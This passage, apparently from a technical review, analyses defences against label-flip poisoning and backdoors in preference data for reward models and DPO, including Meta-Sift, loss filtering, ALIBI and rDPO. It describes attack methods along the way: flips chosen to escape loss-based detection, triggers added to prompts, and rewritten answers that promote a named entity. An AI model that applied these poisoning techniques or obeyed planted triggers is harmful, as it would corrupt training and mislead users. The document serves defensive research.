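Zeng and colleagues ran their comparison to show the need for their own method, Meta-Sift, another of the defences Wu and colleagues tried. It aims to find a small set of examples that are almost certainly clean, rather than remove all the poisoned ones. Many other defences need such a set and are very sensitive to errors in it. One detector of poisoned images caught 99.95% of them when it had 100 clean images to learn from, but 3% when one of the 100 was poisoned.

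Meta-Sift assumes that a model trained only on clean data will have a high loss on poisoned data. The defender therefore looks for the split of the dataset where a model trained on one part has the highest loss on the other. Trying every split is impossible, so Zeng and colleagues give each example a weight between 0 and 1. A small second network sets each weight from the example's current loss. The main model trains on the weighted data, while the second network adjusts the weights to raise the loss on low-weight examples.

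They repeat this with several independently trained pairs of networks, giving each pair a randomly cropped, rotated or blurred copy of every image, and average the resulting weights. The images with the highest average weights in each class form the clean set.

In each of the twelve attacks that Zeng and colleagues tried on CIFAR-10, Meta-Sift selected 1,000 images, none of them poisoned. These included the attack that relabelled cats as dogs, on which the spectral scores had been useless. So in classification, a different method can detect flipped labels that spectral scores miss.

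Wu and colleagues left Meta-Sift out of their language-model experiment. The method is hard to run at that scale because it trains several copies of the model and needs extra gradient calculations to adjust the weights. Zeng and colleagues found that it needed too much computation to apply to all of ImageNet at once, and LLaMA-7B has several hundred times as many parameters as the network they used for CIFAR-10. For the smaller domains, Wu and colleagues plot Meta-Sift's results but don't give numbers in the text. They conclude that none of the defences was consistently effective.

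The small size of the clean set is an obstacle even where little computation is needed. Zeng and colleagues could reliably select about 5% of a dataset, which they write is too little to train a good model directly. For one of the MuJoCo environments, 5% would be about 60 pairs. A defender would need a second defence that works with so small a clean set, and the defences that Zeng and colleagues combined with Meta-Sift were all for classifiers.

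The assumption behind the split is also weaker for preference data. Suppose most annotators like warm answers and a minority like blunt ones. A model trained on the majority's pairs will have a high loss on the minority's, so the split with the highest loss may separate two groups of honest annotators. For images, Zeng and colleagues select the same number of examples from each class, which keeps every class represented in the clean set. Preference pairs aren't labelled by taste, so the procedure could treat an uncommon taste as poison.

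## Removing the pairs with the highest loss

The spectral method fails partly because its squared scores hardly register which way a difference vector points. Loss depends on exactly that: if a model has learned the true order of a pair, the loss is low under the right label and high under the flipped one. The loss-outlier defence uses this difference in three steps:

1. Train a model on the whole dataset, false labels included.
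2. Compute the loss of every pair and remove the α·B pairs with the highest loss, where B is the assumed number of flips and α is a safety factor. Wu and colleagues set α to 1.5.
3. Train a new model on the remaining pairs.

The defender therefore removes the pairs whose labels the trained model contradicts most strongly. For this to work, the model must have learned the true preferences despite the false labels, and it must contradict few honest labels. (Some training objectives keep every pair and give high-loss pairs less weight, which relies on the same signal.)

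### How well loss identifies poisoned images

Both conditions can hold in classification. In *Robust Anomaly Detection and Backdoor Attack Detection Via Differential Privacy*, Du, Jia and Song (2019) altered four pixels in the corner of some images from MNIST, a dataset of 60,000 handwritten digits. They labelled each altered image as the next digit up, so a marked 3 was labelled "4". They then trained a network on the poisoned data and ranked the images by loss.

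| Poisoned share of the images | Marked test images given the attacker's label | Chance that a poisoned image has a higher loss than a clean one | Average precision of the ranking |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 48% | 99% | 73% |
| 1% | 97% | 95% | 27% |
| 5% | 98% | 79% | 15% |

Average precision is roughly the share of poison among the images removed so far, averaged as the defender works down the ranking. A random ranking would score 50% in the third column and no more than the poisoned share in the fourth.

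At a poisoning rate of 0.5%, the network had only half learned the trigger, so the poisoned images still had a high loss. At 5%, it had learned the trigger thoroughly, and high loss was a much weaker sign of poisoning. The defence can therefore fail on classifiers too, once the model has learned the poison.

Du and colleagues solved the problem in their case by capping the size of each image's gradient during training, so that a few unusual images couldn't affect the model much more than ordinary ones. With this cap, the model gave the attacker's label to fewer than 0.4% of the marked test images, and a poisoned image had a higher loss than a clean one more than 99.7% of the time at all three poisoning rates. Accuracy on ordinary images fell from about 99% to just under 98%.

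Koh and Liang, in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions* (2017), flipped a random 10% of the labels in a classification task and simulated a person checking the examples one by one. Checking the highest-loss examples first repaired the dataset less efficiently than using their own method, which estimates the loss each example would have if the model had not trained on it. A plausible reason is that training had already lowered the loss of some of the flipped examples.

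### Results on reward models

Wu and colleagues found that the loss-outlier defence had no significant effect on their strongest attacks in the language-model setting, where promotion and demotion still succeeded almost every time. It made little difference in most of the MuJoCo runs or on the Amazon ratings. In Atari it did nearly as well as the best defence they tried, ALIBI, which uses differential privacy to limit how much any single training example can affect the model. But attacks in Atari were still fairly successful when the attacker flipped 10% of the labels.

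Wu and colleagues gave the defender an advantage by basing the number of removed pairs on the attacker's actual budget, which a real defender would have to guess.

They report how well the attacks worked after the defence, but not how many flipped pairs it removed. Min, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Impact of Human Feedback via Influence Functions*, measured detection directly. They took 15,000 pairs from HH-RLHF and flipped 6.6% of the labels to favour longer answers. In a second experiment, they flipped 4.2% to favour sycophantic answers, which flatter or agree with the user. They trained a reward model based on Llama 3 8B on each dataset and ranked the pairs by the probability the model gave the recorded winner, which is equivalent to ranking them by loss.

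A flipped pair ranked as more suspicious than an unflipped one 62% of the time in the length experiment and 59% in the sycophancy experiment, compared with 50% for guessing. Removing 80% of the flipped pairs would also have meant removing 64% of the unflipped pairs for length and 70% for sycophancy. Du and colleagues tested a very different attack, a backdoor in images of digits, and the comparable figure at a 5% poisoning rate was 79%.

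Min and colleagues did better, with 80% and 71%, by estimating how each training pair affected the model's loss on a small set of trusted pairs. But they had to choose trusted pairs to suit the bias they were looking for. To find the flips that favoured long answers, for example, they used pairs in which the shorter answer had won. A defender who doesn't know what the attacker wants can't choose trusted pairs as well.

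### An attack that makes answers longer

*RLHFPoison* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2023) reports the second test of the defence against a deliberate attack. The two tests aren't fully independent, because the team overlaps with that of Wu and colleagues and both used LLaMA-7B and harmlessness labels from the PKU-SafeRLHF data. Unlike Wu and colleagues, Wang and colleagues wanted the finished language model to write longer answers, which cost more to produce, while remaining about as safe as before.

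They selected the labels to flip in three steps. First, they kept the pairs in which the shorter answer had won. Of these, they used a reward model trained on clean data to select the pairs whose loss would change least if the label were flipped, keeping enough to make up 25% of the training data. Finally, they flipped the pairs with the largest difference in length, up to 5% of the training data.

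The second step makes the flips hard to find by loss. For a pair with margin z under the clean model, flipping the label changes the loss by

−log σ(−z) − (−log σ(z)) = z

so the attacker is choosing pairs with margins close to zero. At a margin of 0.5, the loss is 0.47 under the right label and 0.97 under the wrong one. Under the same model, an honest annotator who picks the weaker answer in a pair with a margin of 2 produces a loss of 2.13, so a defender would remove that honest pair first.

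Wang and colleagues included this step to protect the model's safety, and it came at a cost to the attack. Without it, the average answer grew to 116 tokens instead of 86, but the share of harmful answers rose to 16.7%. (Tokens are the word fragments that a language model reads and writes.)

As a defence, they removed the 5% of pairs with the highest loss and repeated the training.

| Measure | Clean labels | 5% of labels flipped | Flipped, then filtered |
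|---|---|---|---|
| Average answer length in tokens | 63.1 | 85.6 | 76.8 |
| Answers longer than the clean model's | – | 73.1% | 65.3% |
| Pairs in which the reward model favours the longer answer | 41.5% | 50.2% | 49.5% |
| Answers that a moderation model classes as harmful | 7.4% | 9.9% | 12.0% |

The filter undid about two fifths of the increase in length. It barely changed how often the reward model favoured the longer answer, which suggests that most of the flipped pairs were still in the data. The share of harmful answers rose further, so the filtered model was worse on safety than the attacked one.

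Wang and colleagues conclude that the filter can damage safety training. One possible reason is that it removes some honest pairs that have a high loss because they teach something about harm that the model hasn't learned yet. The comparison doesn't include a model trained on clean data with the same filter, so it can't show how much of the damage comes from removing honest pairs and how much from the flips that remain.

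### How often honest annotators disagree

An annotator who honestly prefers the blunt presentation answer creates the same record as an attacker who flips that pair's label, so the two records have the same loss under any given model. How badly this hurts the defence depends on how common such honest choices are.

People often disagree even with their own earlier choices. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten participants judged the same pairs again three days later, without seeing what they had chosen the first time. They preferred the same answer as before in 68% of 75 comparisons.

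Different people disagree at least as much. *Whose Gold?* (Jha, 2026) analysed MultiPref, a dataset of 10,461 comparisons in which two crowdworkers and two screened experts judged every pair. The two experts gave different verdicts on 50.1% of the pairs, counting a tie as a verdict. Among pairs where the experts agreed with each other and the crowdworkers did too, the two groups still chose opposite winners 9.2% of the time. The rate for the whole dataset is probably higher, because pairs on which each group agrees internally tend to be easier. A defender can't avoid the problem by setting aside pairs from evenly matched models, because experts and crowdworkers disagreed about as often when the models were far apart in quality.

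Numerical ratings are no more stable. According to *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026), in PRISM, a dataset of scored conversations, the typical annotator's scores differed by at least 15 points on more than half of the pairs of similar prompts they rated.

Careful instructions reduce disagreement between annotators but don't eliminate it. In *Omni-Reward* (2025), PhD students had explicit written criteria for every comparison, but 15% of the samples were still discarded because the annotators couldn't agree on a winner. In *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025), people who labelled pairs a second time matched the original human labels 76% to 81% of the time, and *TaP* (2025) reports nearly 80% agreement between human annotators.

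These disagreement rates overstate the share of labels that go against the majority, because two annotators disagree whenever exactly one of them goes against it. If each annotator does so independently with probability q, two annotators disagree with probability 2q(1 − q). A disagreement rate of 20% then corresponds to q = 11%, and a rate of 32% to q = 20%.

Direct estimates of the noise in HH-RLHF are similar or somewhat higher. Min and colleagues asked human reviewers to check 100 random pairs, and the reviewers judged 13 to be mislabelled and another 18 to be ties. *Clean First, Align Later* (Yeh and Li, 2025) puts the noise at 20% to 30%.

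### The base rate

In the language-model experiment of Wu and colleagues, the attacker flipped 0.3% of about 30,000 labels, or 90, and the defender removed 135 pairs. Suppose that 25% of the pairs, or 7,500, are honest but have a high loss. That is towards the upper end of the estimates above, none of which comes from this particular dataset. If the filter can't tell these pairs from the flipped ones, the expected number of flips among the removed pairs is

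135 × 90 / (7,500 + 90) = 1.6

The defender catches one or two flips and leaves at least 88 in place. If the rate of honest dissent were lower, at 11%, there would be about 3,300 such pairs, and the defender would catch three or four flips.

Loss would have to separate flipped pairs from honest high-loss pairs very sharply to change this result. To catch half of the flips in the first case, the defender would have to remove 45 of the 90 flipped pairs but only 90 of the 7,500 honest ones. A flipped pair would need to be about 40 times as likely to be removed as an honest one.

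The MNIST digits are an easier case. At a poisoning rate of 0.5%, the training set contained 300 poisoned images. The network misclassified 1.1% of ordinary test images. At the same rate, the training set would contain about 640 clean images with a high loss, roughly two for every poisoned one. In the preference example, there are 83 honest high-loss pairs for every flipped one.

Removing so many honest pairs also has little benefit when there is no attack. Yeh and Li trained eight reward models on each of four preference datasets, removed the pairs with the lowest average margin across the eight models, and trained Llama 3 8B on the rest with DPO. A separate reward model then scored the new model's answers. At the removal rates they judged best, the average score rose from 6.00 to 6.33 on HH-RLHF, fell from 4.11 to 3.89 on UltraFeedback and hardly changed on HelpSteer2. On PKU-SafeRLHF,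 it rose from 6.32 to 6.48 when they removed 20% of the pairs, but fell below 6.32 when they removed 10%, 30% or 40%.

Yeh and Li's second judge, GPT-4o, gave more favourable results. It rated the answers at least as good as those from the unfiltered data in 64% to 68% of comparisons, although these figures include ties.

### When the model learns the false labels

Disagreement can't explain the failure in MuJoCo, where the clean data contained none. The defence more likely failed there because the model learned the false labels.

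In the earlier example, the attacker flipped one of ten annotators' labels on a single comparison. The table extends this example to more flips and applies equally to ten different pairs with the same difference vector.

| Labels flipped out of ten | Loss of each flipped pair | Loss of each honest pair |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.30 | 0.11 |
| 3 | 1.20 | 0.36 |
| 5 | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| 7 | 0.36 | 1.20 |
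| 9 | 0.11 | 2.30 |

The defence works as intended when the attacker flips one pair, but when the attacker flips nine, the only honest pair has the highest loss, so the defender removes it and leaves no pair that contradicts the flipped ones.

The similarity-based attacks tend to create groups like the one in the last row. Outcomes similar to the worst one in the dataset lose nearly all their comparisons, so an attack that promotes the worst outcome by flipping those labels leaves few honest labels about similar outcomes.

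When a promotion attack fully succeeds, some of its flipped pairs cannot have a high loss. Once the target is at the top of the ranking, any flipped pair that records the target or an exact copy of it as the winner has a margin of zero or more, and so a loss of at most 0.69. The first model in the defence can give such pairs a high loss only if the attack on that model has at least partly failed.

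Networks that can fit individual labels add to the problem. If the neural reward model for the Amazon ratings fitted the poisoned labels as completely as the clean ones, no pair had a loss above 0.69, and the pairs with the highest losses were those with narrow margins, whether their labels were clean or poisoned. Wu and colleagues trained for 2,000 passes through the data in MuJoCo but only 100 in Atari, where the defence did comparatively well. Shorter training may have kept the network from fitting the poisoned labels as closely, but the networks and data also differed, and nobody has tested this explanation.

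Stopping training early only partly solves the problem. At the start of DPO, every margin is zero, so every pair has the same loss and ranking them by loss cannot identify the flipped ones. Once the model has learned the majority's preferences but not yet the individual labels, it will give flipped pairs a high loss, but it will also give a high loss to every honest minority choice.

Koh and Liang used an estimate of what a pair's loss would be if the model had not trained on it. This estimate would help with an isolated flip, but much less with 90 similar flips, because removing one leaves 89 from which the model learns the same thing.

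A defender can avoid this problem by computing the loss with reward models trained on other data, which doesn't contain the flipped labels. Yeh and Li tried a version of this on unattacked data, checking each label against six public reward models. Removing the pairs that a majority of the six contradicted raised the average score on PKU-SafeRLHF from 6.32 to 8.48, far more than the filter based on the dataset's own reward models did. But removing only the pairs that all six contradicted lowered the score to 3.27, a surprisingly large drop given that this rule removes fewer pairs. The model that produced these scores was also a public reward model, so it may rate responses similarly to the six used for filtering. This method also can't distinguish a flipped label from an honest preference that the reward models contradict.

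## Training objectives that correct for random label noise

Defenders can keep every pair and change how the model learns from them, which avoids having to decide which pairs to filter out. ALIBI, the last of the four defences that Wu and colleagues borrowed from classification, works this way, as do several newer versions of DPO.

### Adding noise to the labels

Malek, Mironov and colleagues designed ALIBI to protect privacy (*Antipodes of Label Differential Privacy*, 2021). In one of their examples, an advertising network predicts which users will respond to an advert. The network already knows the users' profiles, but only the advertiser should know the labels, which record how each user responded.

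A training method has label differential privacy if changing any one label hardly changes which model is likely to come out. For any two datasets D and D′ that differ in a single label, and any set S of possible models, it guarantees that

P(training on D gives a model in S) ≤ e^ε · P(training on D′ gives a model in S)

A smaller ε means stronger privacy. The guarantee also means that an attacker who flips one label can't make any outcome more than e^ε times as likely.

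ALIBI stands for "additive Laplace with iterative Bayesian inference". Applied to a preference pair, which has only two possible labels, it works as follows:

1. Write the label as two numbers: (1, 0) if the first output won and (0, 1) if the second did.
2. Before training, add random noise to both numbers and discard the original label. The noise follows a Laplace distribution with a standard deviation of 2√2/ε.
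3. At each training step, compute how likely the current model thinks each output is to win. Combine this with the noisy numbers by Bayes' rule.
4. Train the model on the resulting probabilities instead of on the label.

Let z be the model's margin in the true order of the pair, so that it gives the true winner a probability of σ(z). Bayes' rule in step 3 changes this to σ(z + e), where e is the evidence in the noisy numbers and always lies between −ε and ε. The label then pulls on the margin with weight

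σ(z + e) − σ(z)

At ε = 2, a flipped label that contradicts a margin of 4 has a weight of at most 0.10, compared with 0.98 in ordinary training. This makes a model hard to mislead once it has confidently learned the true order, but equally hard to correct if it has confidently learned the false one. At a margin of −4, a true label also has a weight of at most 0.10.

More seriously, the Bayesian step corrects only for the noise that ALIBI adds. It treats the labels from before step 2 as true, including any that an attacker has flipped. Given enough similar pairs, the added noise averages out and the model learns the proportions in the poisoned labels. ALIBI can therefore hide an isolated false label, but not a large group of false labels that agree.

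The privacy guarantee weakens for groups in the same way. An attacker who flips K labels can make an outcome up to e^(Kε) times as likely. To limit the effect of 90 flips to a factor of e, the defender would need ε = 1/90, which means adding noise with a standard deviation of about 255 to numbers that differ by 1. Even much weaker noise lowers accuracy. On CIFAR-10, Malek and colleagues reached 94% accuracy at ε = 8, 84% at ε = 2.1 and 71% at ε = 1, compared with about 95.5% for a similar network without privacy.

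These experiments measured accuracy and privacy rather than resistance to poisoning, but one of them was similar to a poisoning test. Malek and colleagues gave 1,000 training images a random false label, then tried to work out from the trained network which false label each image had received. They did clearly better than guessing for the CIFAR-100 networks they trained with ALIBI. For the CIFAR-10 network with ε = 1, they couldn't be sure they did better than guessing. So ALIBI stops a network from learning individual false labels only at settings that also greatly reduce accuracy.

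### ALIBI on reward models

Wu and colleagues found ALIBI the most effective of their four defences in several settings. On the Amazon ratings, at a poisoning rate of 10%, it cut the best attack's success rate from 100% to about 60% for promotion and about 40% for demotion. It also helped considerably in the MuJoCo environments Hopper and Walker2D, but not in the third, Reacher.

A 60% success rate is still bad for the defender, because it means the outcome that was worst in the dataset now ranks above a typical one.

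ALIBI had no effect in the language-model setting, although the attacker had flipped only 0.3% of the labels. The repetitive dataset is a plausible reason. If the 90 flips involve nearly identical answers, they form a consistent group that a model can learn from despite the noise. Wu and colleagues did not test this, and the difference might also come from the model's size or the amount of noise they added.

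### A loss that is right on average

ALIBI corrects for noise that the defender has added. In *Provably Robust DPO*, Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan (2024) apply a similar correction to noise already in the labels. They borrow a noise model from binary classification, in which each label independently has the same probability η of being wrong. They assume that the defender knows η or can estimate it by trying several values.

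Write ℓ(z) = −log σ(z) for the ordinary DPO loss of a pair, where z is now the margin in the recorded order. The corrected loss, which they call rDPO, is

[(1 − η) ℓ(z) − η ℓ(−z)] / (1 − 2η)

With η = 0.3, this comes to 1.75 ℓ(z) − 0.75 ℓ(−z). The method adds weight to the recorded label and subtracts part of the loss that the opposite label would have caused. If 70% of the labels are right and 30% are wrong, the average is

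0.7 × [1.75 ℓ(z) − 0.75 ℓ(−z)] + 0.3 × [1.75 ℓ(−z) − 0.75 ℓ(z)] = ℓ(z)

where z on both sides is the margin in the true order. The errors cancel, and what remains is the loss that clean labels would have produced.

The correction can worsen the update from any single pair, though. Chowdhury and colleagues show that it adds a constant, η/(1 − 2η), to each pair's gradient weight. At η = 0.3 the constant is 0.75. If the model has learned the true order with a margin of 2, the weight of a correctly labelled pair rises from 0.12 to 0.87, and that of a flipped pair from 0.88 to 1.63. They acknowledge that rDPO pushes the model harder in the wrong direction on flipped pairs. The method works because correctly labelled pairs get the same addition and outnumber the flipped ones.

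The method works well when the noise is random. Chowdhury and colleagues trained GPT-2 large, a small language model from 2019, to continue film reviews in a positive tone. They flipped a random 40% of the labels and scored the continuations with a sentiment classifier, on a scale where 1 is fully positive. Plain DPO averaged 0.88, while rDPO averaged 0.99, the same as DPO on clean labels. A version of the correction for reward models raised the RLHF pipeline's score from 0.78 to 0.94.

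By the rDPO paper's analysis, rDPO needs about 1/(1 − 2η)² times as many pairs at a flip rate of η as DPO would need with clean labels. That is about 6 times as many at a flip rate of 30%, and 25 times as many at 40%.

### A comparison under three kinds of flips

In *Robust Direct Preference Optimization Under Preference Label-Flip Attacks*, Yang and colleagues tested rDPO and three related methods against non-random label flips. They used 160,000 training pairs from Stanford Human Preferences, a dataset built from Reddit. A frozen embedding model turned each prompt and response into 384 numbers, and they trained only a linear policy on top, so the gradient shift caused by each flip was exactly constant.

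They flipped 48,000 labels, or 30%, in three ways:

- **Random flips** fall on pairs drawn by chance.
- **Highest-impact flips** fall on the pairs with the greatest flip impact, which are those whose two responses differ most in their features.
- **Targeted flips** steer the policy towards a chosen target. Relative to the starting policy, the target lies as far away as the policy that clean training produces, but in the opposite direction. The attacker picks flips whose gradient shifts together make training settle near it.

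Yang and colleagues call the 30% rate a severe stress test, not an estimate of what real attackers do. To measure the damage, they computed the average policy distance from a model trained with plain DPO on clean labels, using 5,000 held-out prompts with 100 candidate responses each.

The comparison includes rDPO and three other methods. *Towards Robust Alignment of Language Models* (Junkang Wu, Xie and colleagues, 2024) introduces Dr. DPO, which gives more weight to pairs that the model already fits. *Robust LLM Alignment via Distributionally Robust Direct Preference Optimization* (Xu, Vemuri and colleagues, 2025) introduces WDPO and KLDPO, which prepare the model for the worst data within a certain range.

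| Method | Clean labels | Random flips | Highest-impact flips | Targeted flips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain DPO | 0 | 0.041 | 0.155 | 0.289 |
| rDPO | 0 | 0.010 | 0.304 | 1.079 |
| Dr. DPO | about 0 | 0.082 | 0.423 | 1.066 |
| WDPO | 0.096 | 0.098 | 0.101 | 0.103 |
| KLDPO | 0.089 | 0.096 | 0.102 | 0.107 |

Under random flips, rDPO removed three quarters of the damage. Under targeted flips, it made the damage almost four times as large as with no defence. The number of false labels was the same in both cases, and the defender even had the right number: Yang and colleagues set η to the true 30%. (On clean labels they set it to 0, which turns rDPO into plain DPO, so the zero in that column says nothing about a defender who wrongly expects an attack.)

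The random-flip figures are averages over ten runs with different flips, while the targeted figures come from a single attack. The gap between 0.289 and 1.079 is too large to dismiss for that reason, but the exact ratio would probably change with other targets or data.

### Why the correction backfires

Yang and colleagues attribute rDPO's failure to its assumption that labels are flipped independently and at random, which targeted flips violate. A small calculation shows how the correction can then do harm instead of good.

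Suppose the attacker has flipped a share q of the labels in a group of pairs that have the same difference vector and on which all honest annotators agree. Let p be the probability that the model gives to the true winner. In plain DPO, each correctly labelled pair pushes p up with weight 1 − p, and each flipped pair pushes it down with weight p. If no other data interfere, training settles where these effects balance, at p = 1 − q, as in the example of the ten annotators.

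With rDPO and an assumed flip rate of 0.3, both weights rise by 0.75. The balance becomes

(1 − q)(1.75 − p) = q(p + 0.75), so p = 1.75 − 2.5q

| Share of the group flipped, q | True winner's probability, plain DPO | True winner's probability, rDPO |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.70 | 1 |
| 0.4 | 0.60 | 0.75 |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 0.6 | 0.40 | 0.25 |
| 0.7 | 0.30 | 0 |

The correction moves the result away from 0.5, towards the majority label. With random flips at 30%, nearly every large group has a q close to 0.3, and rDPO restores the unanimous preference the flips obscured. Chance flips most of the labels only in small groups. In a group of ten pairs, for example, random flipping reverses six or more about 5% of the time.

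An attacker can concentrate label flips in chosen groups, pushing the flipped share q above one half there and leaving the other groups alone. In the attacked groups, rDPO then treats the remaining honest labels as noise and corrects for them. At q = 0.7, plain DPO would still give the true preference a probability of 0.30, but rDPO reduces it to zero.

The effect also follows from the gradient shift. The two weights sum to 2.5 instead of 1, so the defence makes each flip shift the gradient by 2.5βv instead of βv. This does no lasting harm when flips are random, because the correct labels also gain weight, but it makes shifts that add up in one direction far more damaging.

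rDPO also introduces error in the groups that the attacker has left alone. There q is 0, but rDPO still corrects for 30% of the labels being wrong. The weight of a correctly labelled pair never falls below 0.75, however large the margin is, so the margin keeps growing as long as training continues. The model becomes far too confident about the preferences in these groups.

In the experiment, plain DPO under targeted flips ended at a distance of 30.7 from the parameters that clean training gives. The attacker's target was 40.3 from those same parameters. With rDPO and Dr. DPO the distance was between 54 and 58, so both defences left the model further from the clean result than the attacker had aimed for.

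The same thing would happen to a two-class classifier if an attacker flipped most of the labels in a group of similar examples and the defender used the same correction, because the calculation doesn't require the examples to be pairs. Any difference between classification and preference data must come from how easily an attacker can obtain such a majority.

The size of the effect depends on the assumed flip rate. In the language-model attack by Wu and colleagues, the true rate was 0.3%. If a defender had assumed that rate, rDPO would have multiplied the shift from each flipped label by only 1.006, so it would have behaved almost exactly like plain DPO and left the attack about as effective.

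But developers may also use rDPO against honest errors. On HH-RLHF, Chowdhury and colleagues got better results than plain DPO by assuming a noise rate of 10%. That setting makes each flip 1.25 times as powerful. In a group where the attacker has flipped 60% of the labels, the true winner's probability falls from 0.40 to 0.375. This drop is small, but it would be considerably larger if a developer assumed the 20% to 30% noise that some researchers estimate for this dataset.

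### Trusting the pairs that the model already fits

Dr. DPO doesn't need an assumed flip rate. It weights each pair in proportion to exp(−ℓ/β′), where ℓ is the pair's current DPO loss and β′ is a setting that defaults to 1. Pairs with a high loss count for less, so the method works like a gradual version of the loss-outlier defence.

At the default setting, exp(−ℓ) is σ(z), the probability that the model gives to the recorded winner. If the model favours the true winner by a margin of 2, Dr. DPO therefore multiplies the correctly labelled pair's usual weight of 0.12 by 0.88, and the flipped pair's usual weight of 0.88 by 0.12. Both pairs then have a weight of 0.10, apart from a factor common to all pairs.

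This removes the extra influence that a false label has when the model already ranks the pair correctly, but it also turns training into a majority vote. In the group from the previous calculation, correct and flipped pairs affect the model equally strongly at any margin, so the more numerous side completely determines the result. The true winner's probability rises towards 1 if the attacker has flipped 40% of the labels, but falls towards 0 if the attacker has flipped 60%. In the second case, the correct labels lose influence as their loss rises.

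Yang and colleagues point out that Dr. DPO's loss behaves like a soft minimum, which favours data the model finds easy. The method therefore does the opposite of preparing for the worst case, despite its name, which is short for "distributionally robustifying DPO". If the poisoned pairs are the easy ones, the method increases their influence on training.

Highest-impact flips probably create this situation especially directly. In a linear policy, the margin is the product of the parameters and the difference vector, so pairs with long difference vectors can reach large margins early in training, and this attack reverses those pairs. Dr. DPO would then upweight them first, which may be why it did worse than rDPO here (0.423 against 0.304).

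The majority-vote argument implies that Dr. DPO should differ from plain DPO wherever honest annotators disagree, but the two policies were practically identical on clean labels. Real groups of pairs overlap and share parameters, so the calculation for a single isolated group is only a rough guide.

The result under random flips also conflicts with the method's original tests. Junkang Wu and colleagues trained Pythia-2.8B, an open language model, on HH-RLHF with up to 40% of the labels flipped at random. They measured how often each trained model ranked the response annotators had chosen above the rejected one in test pairs, and how often GPT-4 picked the model's own response over the chosen one.

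| Method | Accuracy, no added flips | Accuracy, 40% flipped | Win rate, no added flips | Win rate, 40% flipped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain DPO | 63.6% | 55.2% | 54.4% | 49.0% |
| rDPO | 64.4% | 57.1% | 52.2% | 53.5% |
| Dr. DPO | 66.2% | 58.8% | 56.7% | 61.7% |

Dr. DPO was the best method here, but in the comparison by Yang and colleagues it doubled the damage from random flips. The two tests measure different things. A model that exaggerates the majority's preferences can write responses that a judge likes and still differ greatly from the policy that DPO would have produced from clean labels. The win rates also deserve some caution, because Dr. DPO reportedly did better with 40% of the labels flipped than with none, which is hard to explain except by chance or a quirk of the judge.

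Both papers support the narrower claim that reweighting can help when errors are scattered. Neither includes a test of Dr. DPO on a fully trained language model under targeted label flips.

### Training for the worst case

WDPO and KLDPO were the only methods in the comparison that did about equally well against every kind of flip. Xu and colleagues designed them for a different problem. Preferences vary between regions, social groups and periods, so a model trained on one population's choices may serve another population badly. They therefore look for the policy that minimises the loss under the least favourable data distribution near the observed one:

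minimise over θ: the maximum, over all P with distance(P, P₀) ≤ r, of the average loss under P

where θ stands for the policy's parameters, P₀ is the distribution of the training data and r sets how far the imagined distribution may differ from it. WDPO measures this distance by how far the data would have to move (the Wasserstein distance), and KLDPO by the KL divergence. Both problems are too hard to solve exactly for a language model, so in practice developers use approximations.

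KLDPO's approximation gives more weight to pairs with an above-average loss, whereas Dr. DPO gives them less. In the version Yang and colleagues ran, a pair whose loss is 0.1 above the average gets about 7 times the normal weight, and one whose loss is 0.1 below gets about a seventh. This protects flipped pairs that contradict an honest majority just as much as honest pairs that contradict a poisoned one.

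WDPO's approximation adds a penalty on how sensitive the loss is to small changes in the features. For a linear policy, this penalty grows with the squared distance between the current and starting parameters, so it keeps the policy near its starting point.

Under targeted flips, the two methods cut the policy distance from 0.289 to 0.103 and 0.107. But their distances were already 0.096 and 0.089 on clean labels, more than twice the distance that 30% random flips caused in plain DPO. Their distances hardly changed between columns, but this is weaker evidence of protection than it looks, because a policy that ignored the labels and stayed at its starting point would also have the same distance in every column.

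The same trade-off appears in a much simpler control. When Yang and colleagues added an ordinary penalty on the squared distance from the starting parameters to plain DPO, the policy distance was 0.069 on clean labels and 0.130 under targeted flips. Much of WDPO's benefit may therefore come from learning less from both true and false labels. KLDPO could have a similar effect because all pairs have the same loss at the start of training, and any step that raises the loss of some pairs immediately increases their weight, which counteracts the step.

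WDPO and KLDPO hold the model back more or less strongly depending on their settings, and Yang and colleagues report one setting for each. In experiments with Llama models of 1 to 8 billion parameters, Xu and colleagues found that both methods outperformed DPO when test preferences differed from training preferences, so both can learn useful preferences with suitable settings. Xu and colleagues did not test the methods against an attacker, so it is an open question whether they can learn useful preferences and still resist targeted flips.

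## Detecting injected and backdoored preference pairs

Flipping a pair's label adds no new text to the dataset. But an attacker who wants a backdoor has to add a trigger to some prompts, and one who wants the model to mention a particular product usually has to write answers that mention it. The defender can then search for the added text instead of judging whether a label is false.

Baumgärtner, Gao and colleagues (2024), in *Best-of-Venom*, wanted a language model to praise or criticise a chosen name, such as a company or a political group, even when nobody had asked about it. They used a second language model to rewrite answers from two preference datasets so that each mentioned the name in the desired tone, and they added pairs in which the rewritten answers were marked as preferred. Pathmanathan, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025), in *Is Poisoning a Real Threat to DPO?*, kept the existing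 answers but added a trigger to the end of some prompts and flipped the labels of those pairs, so that the model would answer harmfully whenever the trigger appeared.

Fu and colleagues used both approaches in PoisonBench, adding a trigger in all eight scenarios. In four, they had a language model work a brand or a political subject into the preferred answer. In the other four, they flipped labels to make the trained model's answers less helpful, truthful, honest or faithful to instructions.

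| Study | Text the attacker adds | Preference data | Models | Poisoning rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baumgärtner and colleagues | Rewritten answers | Stanford Human Preferences (SHP), about 349,000 pairs | FLAN-T5: reward model with 3 billion parameters, language model with 11 billion | 1% |
| Baumgärtner and colleagues | Rewritten answers | Helpfulness part of HH-RLHF, about 44,000 pairs | The same | 4.6% |
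| Pathmanathan and colleagues | Trigger only, with flipped labels | Harmlessness part of HH-RLHF, 42,537 pairs | Llama 2, Mistral and Gemma, 7 billion each | 0.1% to 5% |
| Fu and colleagues | Trigger and rewritten answers | HH-RLHF, 160,800 pairs | 22 models, 0.5 to 32 billion | 3% |
| Fu and colleagues | Trigger only, with flipped labels | UltraFeedback, about 62,000 pairs | The same | 5% |

### Answers rewritten to resemble the originals

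At least half of the pairs that Baumgärtner and colleagues injected matched a rewritten answer with the answer that had originally lost. In the rest, the losing answer mentioned the name in the wrong tone, which trained the reward model to take tone into account. Without this second kind of pair, the model favoured almost any mention of the name, kind or hostile.

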